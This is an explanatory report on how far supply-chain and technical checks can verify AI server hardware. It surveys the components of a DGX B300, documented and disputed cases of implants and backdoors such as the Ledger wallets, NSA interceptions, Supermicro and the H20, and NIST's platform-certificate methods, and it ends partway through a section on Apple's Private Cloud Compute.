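# Verifying server hardware: how far supply-chain checks can show what GPUs and other components do

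## What is inside an AI server and what verifying it could mean

An AI server is a computer in which graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the computing. Training or running an AI model consists largely of multiplications, and a GPU performs huge numbers of them in parallel. Most organisations that operate these servers did not design the chips inside them. Google and Microsoft design their own AI processors, but both were also running racks of NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, by November 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

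Hardware verification means finding out what a purchased machine contains and does. Methods include tracing serial numbers and shipping papers, running cryptographic checks, and dissolving a chip's casing in acid to examine the chip under an electron microscope. An operator may worry about a thief in a warehouse, a saboteur in a factory, or the vendor itself, and a check that rules out one of these threats can be useless against another.

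### Inside one eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a reasonable example of an AI server. It is 44 cm tall, weighs 168 kg with its power supplies and draws 14.5 kW, according to the *DGX B300 User Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025). Two sliding trays hold most of the electronics. The GPU tray has eight B300 GPUs, two NVSwitch chips that pass data between them, and eight ConnectX-8 network cards for communicating with other servers. Each GPU has its own 288 GB of memory, in stacks of memory chips beside the processor silicon in the same package.

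The motherboard tray holds two Intel Xeon central processors (CPUs), which run the operating system, and 2 TB of main memory. The server also has ten solid-state drives, twelve power supplies and two BlueField-3 cards. A BlueField is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors. Each BlueField-3 has 16 processor cores and 32 GB of memory, according to NVIDIA's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*.

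Another small computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), lets an administrator manage the server remotely through its own network port. The administrator can see the screen, type on a virtual keyboard, attach a remote disk, replace firmware and cut the power. The BMC keeps working even when too few power supplies are running for the rest of the server to start. The default username and password are both "admin", and NVIDIA advises customers to change them and keep the port on an isolated network. This eight-GPU server therefore contains at least three computers besides the main one, each with a network connection.

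Nearly every component in an AI server has firmware, which is software stored in the component that controls it at a level below the operating system. The August 2026 list in NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* has 21 entries, including parts from Broadcom, Intel, Micron and the power-supply maker Delta. Each power supply has three firmware versions to track.

How much that firmware matters depends on what the component can access. Most of the fast parts connect to the CPU over PCI Express (PCIe), and a PCIe device can normally read and write main memory without the CPU copying the data for it. This direct memory access makes network cards fast, but it also lets a network card with a hidden function access any memory the operating system has left open to it. A circuit in the CPU, the IOMMU, can confine each device to an assigned region of memory if the operator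 has configured it to do so.

| Part of a DGX B300 | Own firmware | Main memory | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs (8) | Yes | Yes, over PCIe | Through the ConnectX-8 cards, which connect to them directly |
| CPUs (2) | Yes | Yes | Through the network cards |
| Memory modules | None on NVIDIA's list | They are the main memory | No |
| NVSwitch chips (2) | Yes | They move data between the GPUs' own memories | No |
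| ConnectX-8 cards (8) | Yes | Yes, over PCIe | Yes, 800 Gb/s each |
| BlueField-3 DPUs (2) | Yes | Yes, over PCIe | Yes, storage and management networks |
| BMC | Yes | Often, depending on the board | Yes, its own 1 Gb/s port |
| PCIe switches (2) | Yes | They carry other parts' traffic to it | No port of their own |
| Solid-state drives (10) | Yes | Yes, over PCIe | No |
| Power supplies (12) | Yes | Normally no | No |
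| Programmable logic for power-up and reset | Yes | Normally no | No |
| Boards and cables | No | They carry the signals | They carry the signals |

The memory column is based on the kind of connection each part uses, and a particular board can differ. A part marked "no" can still do harm. For example, a power supply that cannot read memory can still turn the server off.

For its newer eight-GPU machine, the DGX Rubin NVL8, NVIDIA specifies the same model of Intel processor and a power draw of about 24 kW. The largest buyers increasingly buy whole racks. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs. The CPU and GPU share one address space, so software can treat their memories as a single pool. The rack's BlueField-4 DPUs each have 64 cores and run networking, storage and security services separately from the main processors. Racks also add parts to verify.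 For the previous generation, NVIDIA publishes separate firmware procedures for the compute trays, the NVLink switches, the power shelves and the network cards.

### How big a GPU is

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose about 858 mm² at a time, which limits die size. Engineers call this the reticle limit. NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 came close to it at 814 mm², according to a magazine article on Readly (2024). The H100 contains 80 billion transistors.

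NVIDIA says that Blackwell, the generation in the DGX B300, has 208 billion transistors on two dies, but it does not give their area. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* infers that each die is over 800 mm² from NVIDIA's description of them as reticle-sized. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) supports this with an independent teardown of a GPU from a Supermicro server, which found two dies near the reticle limit. NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* states that Rubin has 336 billion transistors, again on two dies at the reticle limit, so its processor silicon totals roughly 1,700 mm² at most.

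A malicious circuit can be tiny by comparison. A NAND gate, a basic building block of digital logic, takes four transistors, so a thousand transistors make about 250 gates. A thousand transistors are about three billionths of the transistors in a Rubin GPU.

Most of the hardware to check is outside the GPU. NVIDIA counts 6 trillion transistors on one Vera Rubin "superchip", a board with two GPUs, a CPU and their memory. The two GPUs account for about 11 percent of those transistors. Most of the rest are presumably in the memory, which other companies design and make.

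### From design to data centre

Engineers start designing a GPU by writing what the circuit should do in a hardware description language. Software converts this description into a network of logic gates, picks a ready-made block of transistors (a standard cell) for each gate, then places the cells and routes the wires between them. The result is a GDSII file, a layer-by-layer drawing of the chip. The vendor's engineers and the companies that supply the design software and cell libraries have access at this stage.

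Outside firms also supply whole pieces of the chip. *The Die is Cast* (Levine 2020) explains that designers license circuit blocks, called IP cores, and build them into their own chips. Some cores arrive as readable code, while others arrive as finished layout, which gives the designer a drawing of the circuit without the description it came from. Levine treats every design stage and software tool as a possible point of attack.

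The GDSII file then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips from other companies' designs. TSMC makes NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. The foundry or a third party uses the file to make masks, the patterned plates that shape the light for each layer. The foundry then builds the chip by repeatedly depositing, patterning and etching material. A complex chip has 20 or more layers of metal wiring. Someone with access to these steps could edit or replace a mask. A subtler attack would alter the impurities in a transistor, which changes how it behaves without changing its outline. Either attack requires detailed knowledge of the chip as well as access to the production line.

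After testing, the dies are packaged. The GPU that TechInsights opened had eight memory stacks from SK hynix beside its two processor dies, joined by TSMC's packaging technology. So the silicon in one "NVIDIA GPU" came from at least two design teams, and the memory has its own supply chain. People at the packaging and test stage can modify the package, edit a finished circuit or run a test that doesn't report what it should. The last of these is presumably the easiest.

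Board assemblers then solder the packages to circuit boards, and a server integrator builds and tests the system. ASUS (2026), which assembles Vera Rubin racks, lists automated optical inspection, BIOS and BMC checks, power cycling, stress tests, NVIDIA's own diagnostics and a powered ageing period before shipment. These are thorough tests for bad solder joints and overheating parts, but they would presumably miss a malicious circuit that stays idle until it receives a particular input.

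Freight companies, distributors and warehouse staff then handle the crates. When the crates arrive, someone other than the operator often unpacks them. A DGX B300 buyer loses the warranty if anyone but NVIDIA's field engineers or partner personnel installs the machine, and for its larger SuperPOD clusters NVIDIA has its own infrastructure team lead the installation and first start-up. Repairs raise the same concerns, because each replacement card or power supply has also come through a supply chain, and the module that holds the BMC is also replaceable. The vendor still has access after delivery, because firmware updates continue for as long as the server is in service.

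Levine, citing industry figures, notes that one semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers. No operator is going to vet them all.

### Three questions about one GPU

Suppose an operator asks whether a GPU from a new server is genuine. The question is about provenance, the record of who designed, made, shipped and handled the part. In this case, NVIDIA has a record of the serial number, TSMC made the dies, and every courier signed for the GPU, so it is genuine.

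Suppose a technician at the mask maker altered one mask before production. Every entry in the provenance record would still be true, since handling masks was that technician's job, but the circuit would no longer match the GDSII file. The GPU would fail on conformance, the agreement between a manufactured part and its design files, and the provenance record would not reveal the failure.

Even if the mask is unaltered and the GPU exactly matches the file the foundry received, one of the licensed blocks could respond to an undocumented command by copying GPU memory to a network card. Provenance and conformance would both be in order, but the GPU would still do something its documentation does not disclose. This is a question of behaviour. Any such undisclosed capability is a hidden function, regardless of who put it there or why, so the term includes a test mode that an engineer forgot to remove.

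A chip can also fail one question and pass the next. For example, a foundry employee could run extra wafers and sell the chips on the side. The chips would have false papers, but their circuitry would be flawless.

Behaviour also differs from the other two because test results can go out of date. Silicon stays as it left the factory, apart from wear, but firmware changes. For example, NVIDIA's August 2026 package for the DGX B300 includes security fixes for the GPU tray and takes under 11 minutes to install there. Once it is installed, the tray no longer runs the firmware that an operator tested in July.

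### Trojans, implants and backdoors

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. It usually has a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, which does the harm. The trigger might be a counter reaching some value or a rare sequence of inputs. The payload might leak a key, give an outsider access or disable the chip. Some trojans have no trigger and run all the time. Some add no transistors, and instead thin a wire so that it fails early or change the impurities in a few transistors.

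An implant is an extra component on a finished board or device. It can sit on the wiring between original chips that are all genuine and match their designs, so examining the chips under a microscope won't find it, and someone has to inspect the board itself.

"Backdoor" is a looser term, meaning a hidden means of access or control in hardware or firmware. Some backdoors come from trojans, which Levine says can provide them, but a designer may also include one deliberately, for debugging or for worse reasons. A search for tampering will not find a backdoor that was part of the original design. Both tampering and undisclosed functions have been documented.

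### Who holds the reference

Most ways of finding a malicious change involve comparing the unit with a golden reference, which is a design file or sample trusted to be clean. Only inspectors who have such a reference can use these methods.

The vendor has the source description and the GDSII file, and the foundry has the GDSII file and the masks. The operator normally has the server, a manual and some binary firmware that people cannot easily read. To get a conformance check on a GPU, the operator therefore has to persuade the vendor either to hand over its most valuable trade secret or to do the comparison itself, in which case the operator has to trust the vendor's result.

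Even with the GDSII file, comparing it with the chip can expose only changes made after the file left the designer. If the vendor designed a hidden function into the chip, or received a design block that already contained one, the function is in both the file and the silicon, and the two match. The check therefore helps an operator who is worried about the foundry a lot, but offers almost nothing if the worry is the vendor.

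Without the file, an operator can still compare units with each other. If two GPUs of the same model and revision look different under a microscope, someone should explain why. This comparison can detect a change to some of the units, but not an altered mask that was used to make all of them.

There may be no golden reference for a chip's behaviour. Levine notes that a designer who licenses a circuit block has no known-clean version to compare it with, and has to rely on looking for unexpected components or signals during testing. The operator of a finished GPU has the same problem with the entire chip, and has less information, because the designer can at least simulate the circuit. In *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (2025), Islam, Tabassum and colleagues found no standard platform for assessing the security of GPUs and other AI chips. They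 write that the existing tools are mostly for performance and general correctness.

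## Tampering and hidden functions found so far

No one has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a GPU or a server processor. In confirmed cases, people have opened finished equipment and added parts to it, and companies have shipped chips with undocumented functions. Two famous allegations, about Supermicro's server boards and NVIDIA's H20 GPU, remain in dispute. As far as the public knows, trojans added at a foundry exist only in laboratories.

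### Implants in Ledger and Trezor wallets

The best-documented recent case involves a hardware wallet, a pocket-sized device that stores the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency and keeps them off ordinary computers. During setup, the wallet shows a 24-word recovery phrase on its own screen. Anyone who has the phrase can rebuild the wallet on another device and take the money.

On 9 October 2026 hundreds of hardware wallets were emptied at the same time, almost all of them from one shop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ledger to review sales and anti-tamper policies*. Ledger, the French company that makes the wallets, announced the next day that it had found an implant in a customer's device. According to a post on X by Ledger's security team, reported by The Block, the implant captured the recovery phrase during setup and sent it out over the mobile phone network. It did not touch the wallet's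 security chip or operating system, or alter any transactions.

Joe Grand, a hardware hacker, had already taken apart an earlier version. In *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant* (2026), he explains that the attackers fitted a smaller battery to make room for their circuit. They replaced the battery's temperature sensor with a fixed resistor and rigged the charge gauge to read 100 percent. Then they connected a microcontroller, 3 mm on each side, to the wires between the security chip and the screen. Its program identified letters by comparing the screen data with stored shapes of the letters a to z, then passed the text to a cellular modem. The attackers had not locked the microcontroller, so Grand could read out its program.

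Ledger's software includes a Genuine Check, which tests cryptographically whether a wallet's security chip came from Ledger. Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026) reports that Mark Karpelès, the former head of the Mt. Gox cryptocurrency exchange, bought a tampered wallet in Malaysia that arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed this check. It passed because the chip was genuine and the check does not test other components, such as the board the attackers had added beside the chip.

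An AI server has many more places for such a board. Someone could tap the wiring next to a GPU whose certificate and firmware are in perfect order. The wallet implant also brought its own mobile connection, so an operator who watched only the company network would never have seen the stolen data leave. (A steel server case in a crowded data hall would presumably make reception worse, but that is hardly a security measure.)

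People found the implants by opening wallets, but it took a while for anyone to act on the findings. Grand's investigation began with an August 2025 Reddit post about Nano X wallets "being sold to steal your crypto". *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) reports that he found implants in several wallets and told Ledger in March 2026. Those wallets came from short-lived, unauthorised online sellers, and the standard advice was to buy from an authorised reseller. By October the attackers had got into the authorised reseller channel too.

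Most of the October thefts were linked to CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller for Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines. A German customer known as Johannes then found implants in two wallets he had bought from different branches of the electronics chain MediaMarkt, which stopped selling Ledger devices as of 13 October. In November Ledger extended its investigation to Berlin and Dubai and called the new cases part of the same incident, according to The Block's *Ledger expands hardware hack investigation to Germany, UAE as new cases emerge* (2026). Ledger had not confirmed any case involving a device from its own website.

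It is still unclear where the attackers got access to the wallets. Ledger says they bought genuine devices, added the hardware and put the units back into reseller channels. It warned resellers never to restock returns. Johannes suspected a deeper problem because a MediaMarkt employee told him that his wallets were new stock and that returns go back to Ledger. An employee also traced at least one unit to Aqipa, a distributor that serves all of Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Store-bought hardware crypto wallets had secret chips installed*. If the tampering happened at a distributor, a shop could have taken every precaution and still sold tampered wallets.

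Estimates of the losses have risen with time, and all of them come from outsiders who traced transfers on public blockchains:

| Who made the estimate | Reported by | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts Specter and Tanuki42, first days | Protos | $72 million to over $86 million |
| Unnamed on-chain researchers, 12 October | Help Net Security | More than $93 million |
| Bitquery, 13 October | Zetter | About $102 million from about 315 accounts |
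| Bitquery, by mid-November | The Block | About $102 million from 335 wallets, plus about $1.68 million from 16 wallets in Dubai and Berlin |

The earliest range of estimated losses appeared in Protos' *Ledger says Southeast Asia reseller linked to $86M draining*. Ledger has not confirmed a total. A blockchain shows money leaving a wallet, but analysts have to infer that an implant was the cause, so the figures could be too high or too low. Bitquery's figure averages about $300,000 per wallet, enough to pay for a lot of hardware work. Karpelès thinks the newest implants were made to order, whereas earlier ones were assembled by hand.

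A rival maker, Trezor, told its partners in October that it had no evidence of compromised devices. On 28 October a customer in Indonesia reported an extra board behind the screen of a Trezor Safe 5, also from CryptoBilis, according to Help Net Security's *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant* (2026). The customer had noticed a difference in weight, but Trezor tells owners not to rely on weighing because small differences can have innocent causes.

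Clubic's *Des circuits espions découverts dans des portefeuilles crypto Trezor* reports that Trezor has since confirmed implants in three Safe 5 wallets, one after a laboratory examination and two from owners' photographs. The company also released firmware that stops the known implants from collecting the phrase, even if nobody removes them, but it came too late to protect any phrase already sent.

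### Network equipment intercepted in transit

States have used the same method on equipment much more like an AI server. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, a June 2010 article in a staff newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how the agency tampered with shipments. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the article became public on 13 May 2014, alongside a book by the journalist Glenn Greenwald.

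The agency intercepted shipments of network devices on their way to targets and redirected them to a secret location. Staff of its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, carefully opened the packages, installed "beacon" implants, repacked the devices and sent them on to their original addresses. Greenwald adds that the equipment included servers as well as routers, and that the agency closed the boxes with a factory seal, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers*.

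The newsletter ranks these operations among the unit's most productive. It also describes a beacon that stayed silent for several months, then contacted the NSA's covert servers and let the agency break further into the device and survey the network around it. An operator who monitored a new machine's traffic for its first few weeks could have seen no sign of the beacon.

This is about as well confirmed as espionage usually can be, because the source is the attacker's own internal account. The extent is much less clear, since the document describes a method and a success story but gives no count of devices. A photograph published with it shows a box with the logo of Cisco, an American network equipment maker, and Cisco complained directly to the US president, according to Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA*.

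Schneier notes in *Entries Tagged "implants"* that by March 2015 Cisco was offering to ship equipment to fake addresses so that an interceptor could not tell which box was going to a sensitive customer. The Register reported at the time that Cisco had also looked for spy chips in its own routers and found none, because it did not know what the NSA's implants looked like. Cisco's customers, who had not designed the routers, had little chance of finding an implant either.

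### The Supermicro reports

Supermicro is an American company that designs server boards and has many of them made in Asia. In *The Big Hack* (2018), Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley of Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added a chip the size of a grain of rice to some of its boards through subcontractors' factories in China. The chip reportedly connected to the BMC, the remote-management computer, and could change instructions on their way to the processor. Bloomberg wrote that the attack reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that these two had found the chips in 2015.

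Bloomberg relied on testimony, saying that 17 people, nearly all anonymous, had confirmed the hardware tampering or other parts of the story. It showed no altered board, X-ray or network log, and its pictures of the chip were illustrations. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware-security trainer whom the article quoted by name, later said in a podcast interview that he had explained to the reporters how such an implant could work in theory. He found it odd that the published attack matched his explanation so closely.

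The companies' denials were unusually specific. Apple said it had never found malicious chips or deliberately planted flaws in any server, and Amazon and Supermicro issued equally firm denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Apple did acknowledge an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory, a much more ordinary problem.

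Supermicro then hired an outside firm, which Reuters identified as Nardello & Co. In December 2018, Supermicro told customers that the firm had tested a representative sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board in Bloomberg's article, boards sold to Apple and Amazon, and newer boards. This is decent evidence against tampering with whole production runs, but weak evidence against the tampering Bloomberg described, which was aimed at selected customers, because the altered boards could have been outside the sample.

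Bloomberg returned to the subject in *The Long Hack* (2021), citing more than 50 people. Some of its new claims were about firmware. According to the article, the Pentagon found in 2010 that thousands of its servers were sending data about its networks to China because of code hidden in the chips that start the machine. The article also reported that hackers had breached Intel in 2014 through Supermicro's update site. Mukul Kumar, a former security chief at the chipmaker Altera, said on the record that officials at a 2015 briefing had described an extra chip on a Supermicro board. His account was based on the briefing, not on seeing a board. Supermicro called the article a mishmash of inaccurate allegations.

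Nobody has publicly produced an altered Supermicro board of the kind Bloomberg described. With one such board, an independent laboratory could have confirmed Bloomberg's claim in a few days by photographing it, comparing it with the layout files and tracing the extra chip's connections. There is no equally quick way to disprove the claim, since no audit could reach every board Supermicro had ever sold.

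The implant was at least physically possible. In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed a working version at a hacker conference in Germany. Hudson tapped the wire between a Supermicro board's BMC and the memory chip holding its firmware, at the spot where a tiny resistor normally sits, and altered the data as it passed. Operators therefore have good reason to inspect that part of a board, though Bloomberg's story remains unproven. The firmware claims are easier to believe, because altering firmware requires no extra part or help from a factory, but they are harder to check years later.

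### The H20 dispute

NVIDIA made the H20 GPU for China, with reduced performance to satisfy US export rules. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the US government let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor" security risks in the chip and hand over supporting documents.

The regulator gave two reasons. American lawmakers had called for advanced chips to carry location tracking, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The first point was true, since the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced that May, would have required location verification in exported chips. But a proposal to require a feature is no evidence that existing chips have it, and the regulator published no command, circuit or network capture from an H20.

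NVIDIA denied it at once. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a post that NVIDIA's GPUs have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and should not have them. His main argument was that hackers would eventually find any built-in kill switch, so it would endanger every customer. He also distinguished such a switch from a phone's "find my device" function, which is software that the owner chooses to turn on.

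That argument explains why NVIDIA would not want a backdoor, but it doesn't let anyone check for one. NVIDIA offered no design files or outside review with the post, and even a sincere denial covers only what the company knows about its own chip, which includes blocks and firmware from other firms. True or not, the accusation served the Chinese government's obvious interest in moving its companies to domestic chips.

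China could have proved its case in a single demonstration by sending a documented sequence of inputs to an unmodified H20 and showing that the chip then reported its location or shut down. A Chinese laboratory had enough chips to try this. NVIDIA's position is harder to prove because reviewers would need the source description of the chip and its firmware, enough time to search both for hidden functions, and some assurance that the chips on sale matched what they had read.

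Until somebody does one or the other, the allegation about the H20 remains unproven, but it is a reason to limit what a GPU can reach on the network.

### Undocumented functions in shipped chips

Researchers have occasionally found what China alleged, a function in a genuine chip that the maker had not disclosed. The most striking example comes from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered the campaign in 2023 after noticing odd traffic from its employees' phones.

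The attackers sent an invisible iMessage and then used a chain of four previously unknown flaws. Late in the chain, they used a set of undocumented registers to bypass a hardware protection that guards the most sensitive memory even from an intruder who controls the core of the operating system. Software controls a circuit by writing to the address of such a register. The attackers wrote some data, a destination in memory and a short check value to the registers, and the hardware put the data at that destination despite the protection.

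Boris Larin and colleagues at Kaspersky, who published the details in December 2023, found no Apple firmware that used these registers and no mention of them in the files that list a phone's hardware. The registers' position suggested a link to the phone's GPU. Larin's best guess was that Apple's engineers or the factory had used them for debugging or testing, or that Apple had left them in by mistake. Kaspersky could not explain how the attackers had learned of the registers.

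Hector Martin, a developer who had spent years working out how Apple's chips behave, offered a more mundane explanation. He argued that the registers gave direct access to a cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip, and that the unexplained check value was the error-correcting code the cache stores beside its data. Engineers need this kind of access to test a cache.

Russia's security service had accused Apple of working with the NSA. Apple replied that it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor into a product. Apple blocked access to the registers with a software update but did not publicly explain what they were for.

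A leftover test circuit and a deliberate backdoor can be identical, differing only in what someone intended. Intent can't be determined by examining the circuit under a microscope, though it might be established from internal documents or a witness. Spies' use of the registers is only weak evidence that they were a deliberate backdoor, because spies often exploit honest mistakes.

Another case offers somewhat stronger evidence of intent. In 2024 Philippe Teuwen of the French security firm Quarkslab examined the FM11RF08S, a chip for contactless door and transit cards from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. He tried commands outside the card standard and found that the chip accepted a secret key shared by every card of that model. Someone who knew the key could recover all of a card's other keys after a few minutes near it.

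Nobody adds a secret key by accident, so a designer clearly chose to include this access. The purpose could have been factory testing or customer support, but the key would still give access to the owner's hardware.

The iPhones and the door cards were genuine, and nothing suggests that their chips differed from the design. Perfect provenance records and a complete comparison with the layout file would not have revealed either hidden function.

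### Who would need access to what

The table sorts attackers by where they work. Smuggled servers and false labels do not count here because they are problems of provenance and do not alter the circuitry.

| Attacker | Access needed | Public case |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller, courier or warehouse worker | Finished units, and time to open and reseal them | Confirmed for Ledger and Trezor wallets, though not who did it or at which point in the chain |
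| Board maker | The board's layout or the assembly line | Disputed (Supermicro); Hudson's demonstration shows that a small implant can work |
| Foundry insider | Masks or production steps, and detailed knowledge of the chip | None confirmed in a server chip; laboratory demonstrations only |
| Chip designer or supplier of a licensed block | The source description or layout before production | Undisclosed functions confirmed (Apple's registers, Fudan's card key); malicious intent not established |
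| State compelling or infiltrating any of these | Legal or covert power over a company or its staff | Confirmed for interception in transit (NSA); disputed for boards (Supermicro) and GPUs (H20) |

### Why nobody has found a foundry trojan in a server

Kaiyuan Yang, Matthew Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed in *A2* (2016) that a foundry trojan is possible by building one. They added a tiny capacitor to a processor, and the capacitor collected a little charge each time a particular wire switched. A program that made the wire switch often enough filled the capacitor, and the processor then gave that program full privileges. Ordinary programs almost never triggered the trojan, and the chip otherwise worked normally. Other researchers have designed trojans specifically for AI hardware, such as HAMLOCK, which divides a backdoor between a neural network and the chip that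 runs it.

The lack of a confirmed case could mean that such trojans are rare or that people are bad at finding them. How much it should reassure an operator depends on the chance of detection. Suppose p is the probability that some server chip on the market carries a foundry trojan, and d is the probability that someone would have found and published it by now if it existed. With no published case, the probability of a trojan should fall from p to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). If p is 10 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability falls to about 1 percent when d is 90 percent, but only to about 9.5 percent when d is 5 percent.

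For server chips, d is probably close to the low end. Few people outside the vendor and the foundry have the layout file they would need to spot an extra circuit. A company that found a trojan would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence agency would have other reasons. The wallet implants were far easier to find because anyone could open the case and look, but more than a year still passed between the first Reddit report and the mass theft that made them news. The thieves exposed that theft by moving money on a public blockchain, whereas copying a model's weights leaves no such public record.

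The better argument that foundry trojans are rare is that attackers have easier options. A foundry insider has to act months before the chips ship, usually without knowing which customer will get which chip, and cannot fix a mistake afterwards. Changing a mask puts the trojan into every chip made with it, which gives more people a chance to notice, and exposure could ruin the foundry. The wallet gang, by contrast, needed a modem and a soldering iron, and the NSA intercepted a parcel. The spies behind Operation Triangulation got into phones without needing access to a factory.

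Foundry trojans are probably rare, because attackers have had easier options, but those options can disappear. An operator with a limited budget should plan first for opened boxes, added boards and altered firmware. Foundry trojans become a serious worry when the operator's likely opponent is a state with influence over a foundry, particularly if the operator has already made the easier attacks difficult.

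## Tracing where the parts came from

An operator is more likely to notice an opened box or a swapped part if somebody recorded the contents before the box left the factory. The record has to be hard to forge, and someone has to compare it with the machine that arrives. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022) is a good starting point. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it for federal agencies, but private companies can also follow it.

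### Suppliers and contracts

Tracing starts before the purchase, because buyers have much less leverage after paying. NIST advises buyers to write into the contract which security requirements are mandatory, what evidence the supplier must provide and how the buyer will check it. The contract should also state whether and when the supplier may use parts from the secondary market. Suppliers should pass the same requirements on to their subcontractors. The buyer should also keep watching for changes in a supplier's ownership, because a new owner may be less honest.

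NIST also wants an inventory of suppliers, but the minimum covers only first-tier suppliers, those that sell directly to the operator. For each one, the operator records the contract, what the company supplies, which systems use it and how critical those systems are. An operator that buys finished GPU servers from one integrator could satisfy the minimum with a single entry, which would omit the foundry and the maker of the GPU's memory.

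Buyers may accept off-the-shelf products without checking them if they have decided in advance which products qualify. That is sensible for a keyboard, but for critical parts NIST recommends inspection before use and periodically afterwards. It leaves each organisation to decide which parts are critical. In an AI server, the obvious parts to start with are those that can both read main memory and reach a network, such as the DPUs.

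### A signed list of parts

NIST has also built a working version of the technical checks, described in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022). The build used laptops and servers from Dell, HP Inc., Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Intel, and hard drives from Seagate.

The method relies on a platform certificate, a digitally signed list of the parts in one particular machine. After assembly, software at the factory reads the manufacturer, model and serial number of each component it can identify. The manufacturer then signs the list with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes to the list.

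Someone could still ship a genuine signed certificate with the wrong machine, so the certificate also identifies a security chip inside the server. In most of the machines, this is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip designed to keep anyone from extracting the keys it holds. Dell's servers also use the BMC this way.

### Shipment and arrival

The factory then seals the server and ships it. Seals are weak evidence on their own, as the NSA's resealed boxes and the shrink-wrapped Ledger wallets showed. They work better if the supplier sends the seal numbers separately, because an interceptor then has to forge a seal with the right number rather than any convincing seal. NIST suggests sending parts and the information about them through different channels, and using a third-party depot to hide who the customer is. Cisco used fake delivery addresses for the same purpose.

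Diamond and colleagues recommend keeping a newly arrived server on an isolated network until it passes verification. An administrator obtains the certificate and runs the manufacturer's checking tool, which verifies the signature, confirms that the security chip is the one in the certificate, and compares the installed parts with the factory's list. If the signature or the chip is wrong, Dell's tool reports a failure before checking any parts.

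| Equipment | Factory record | What the buyer's tool compares with it | How the tool ties the record to the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell server | Signed parts list, kept in the BMC | Current parts inventory | The BMC proves that it holds the right secret key, and the TPM key's serial number matches |
| HPE server | Signed parts list, in secure storage on the server | Current parts inventory | Identity certificates for keys in the TPM |
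| Intel laptops and server | Signed certificate, plus a file of part, batch, lot and serial numbers from Intel's website | Scan of the motherboard, processor, memory, drives, power supplies and some other parts | The TPM key's serial number matches |
| Seagate drive | Certificates in the drive | Signed firmware measurements (the next check in the sequence) | The drive signs a fresh challenge with its own key |

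For most parts, then, the tool compares two lists of names and numbers. This catches a missing processor or a memory module with the wrong serial number. But the software generally gets those numbers from the components themselves, so a counterfeit that reports a copied serial number would presumably pass. An implant that never identifies itself to the server would be on neither list. Seagate's drives are harder to imitate, because a counterfeiter would need a drive's secret key as well as its serial number.

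Another problem is that Intel's tool does not scan GPUs, which account for most of an AI server's price. An operator would have to add them to the inventory by other means.

Diamond and colleagues ran fairly gentle tests. They gave Intel's tool a data file and then a certificate, each from the wrong machine, and the tool rejected both. They also changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine, and the monitoring software detected the change. When they removed the cover of an HP laptop, the laptop locked itself. They say this was not a red-team exercise, in which people play the attacker, and that some of the software was only a proof of concept. The results are good evidence that the tools catch ordinary swaps and mix-ups, but not much evidence that they would catch a forger who knows how they work.

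### Repairs and spare parts

Any repair makes the original list wrong. If a technician replaces a failed memory module, the next comparison will show a mismatch. An operator who gets used to ignoring mismatches no longer benefits from the system.

The demonstration updated the list in several ways. For some laptops, the machine's owner issued a "delta" certificate, which records a change and refers to the manufacturer's original. Intel's customers upload the new configuration to Intel, which generates new certificates. Dell sends its own technicians, whose tools produce a new list for Dell to sign.

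An owner who scans a replacement card and signs a delta certificate has recorded that the card is there, but not where it came from. To trace its origin, the operator needs a delivery record for the spare, and ideally a signed record from its maker. NIST recommends planning the supply of spare parts in advance and including authenticity requirements in repair contracts. An operator with a rack offline and no approved spare will be tempted to buy whatever is available quickly.

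### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the fullest public example of custody checks for AI servers. It handles AI requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or other Apple device can run. The servers use Apple's own chips, so Apple had the design files that an ordinary GPU buyer lacks.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), Apple inventories and takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. The images are important because an implant without a serial number can still show up in them.

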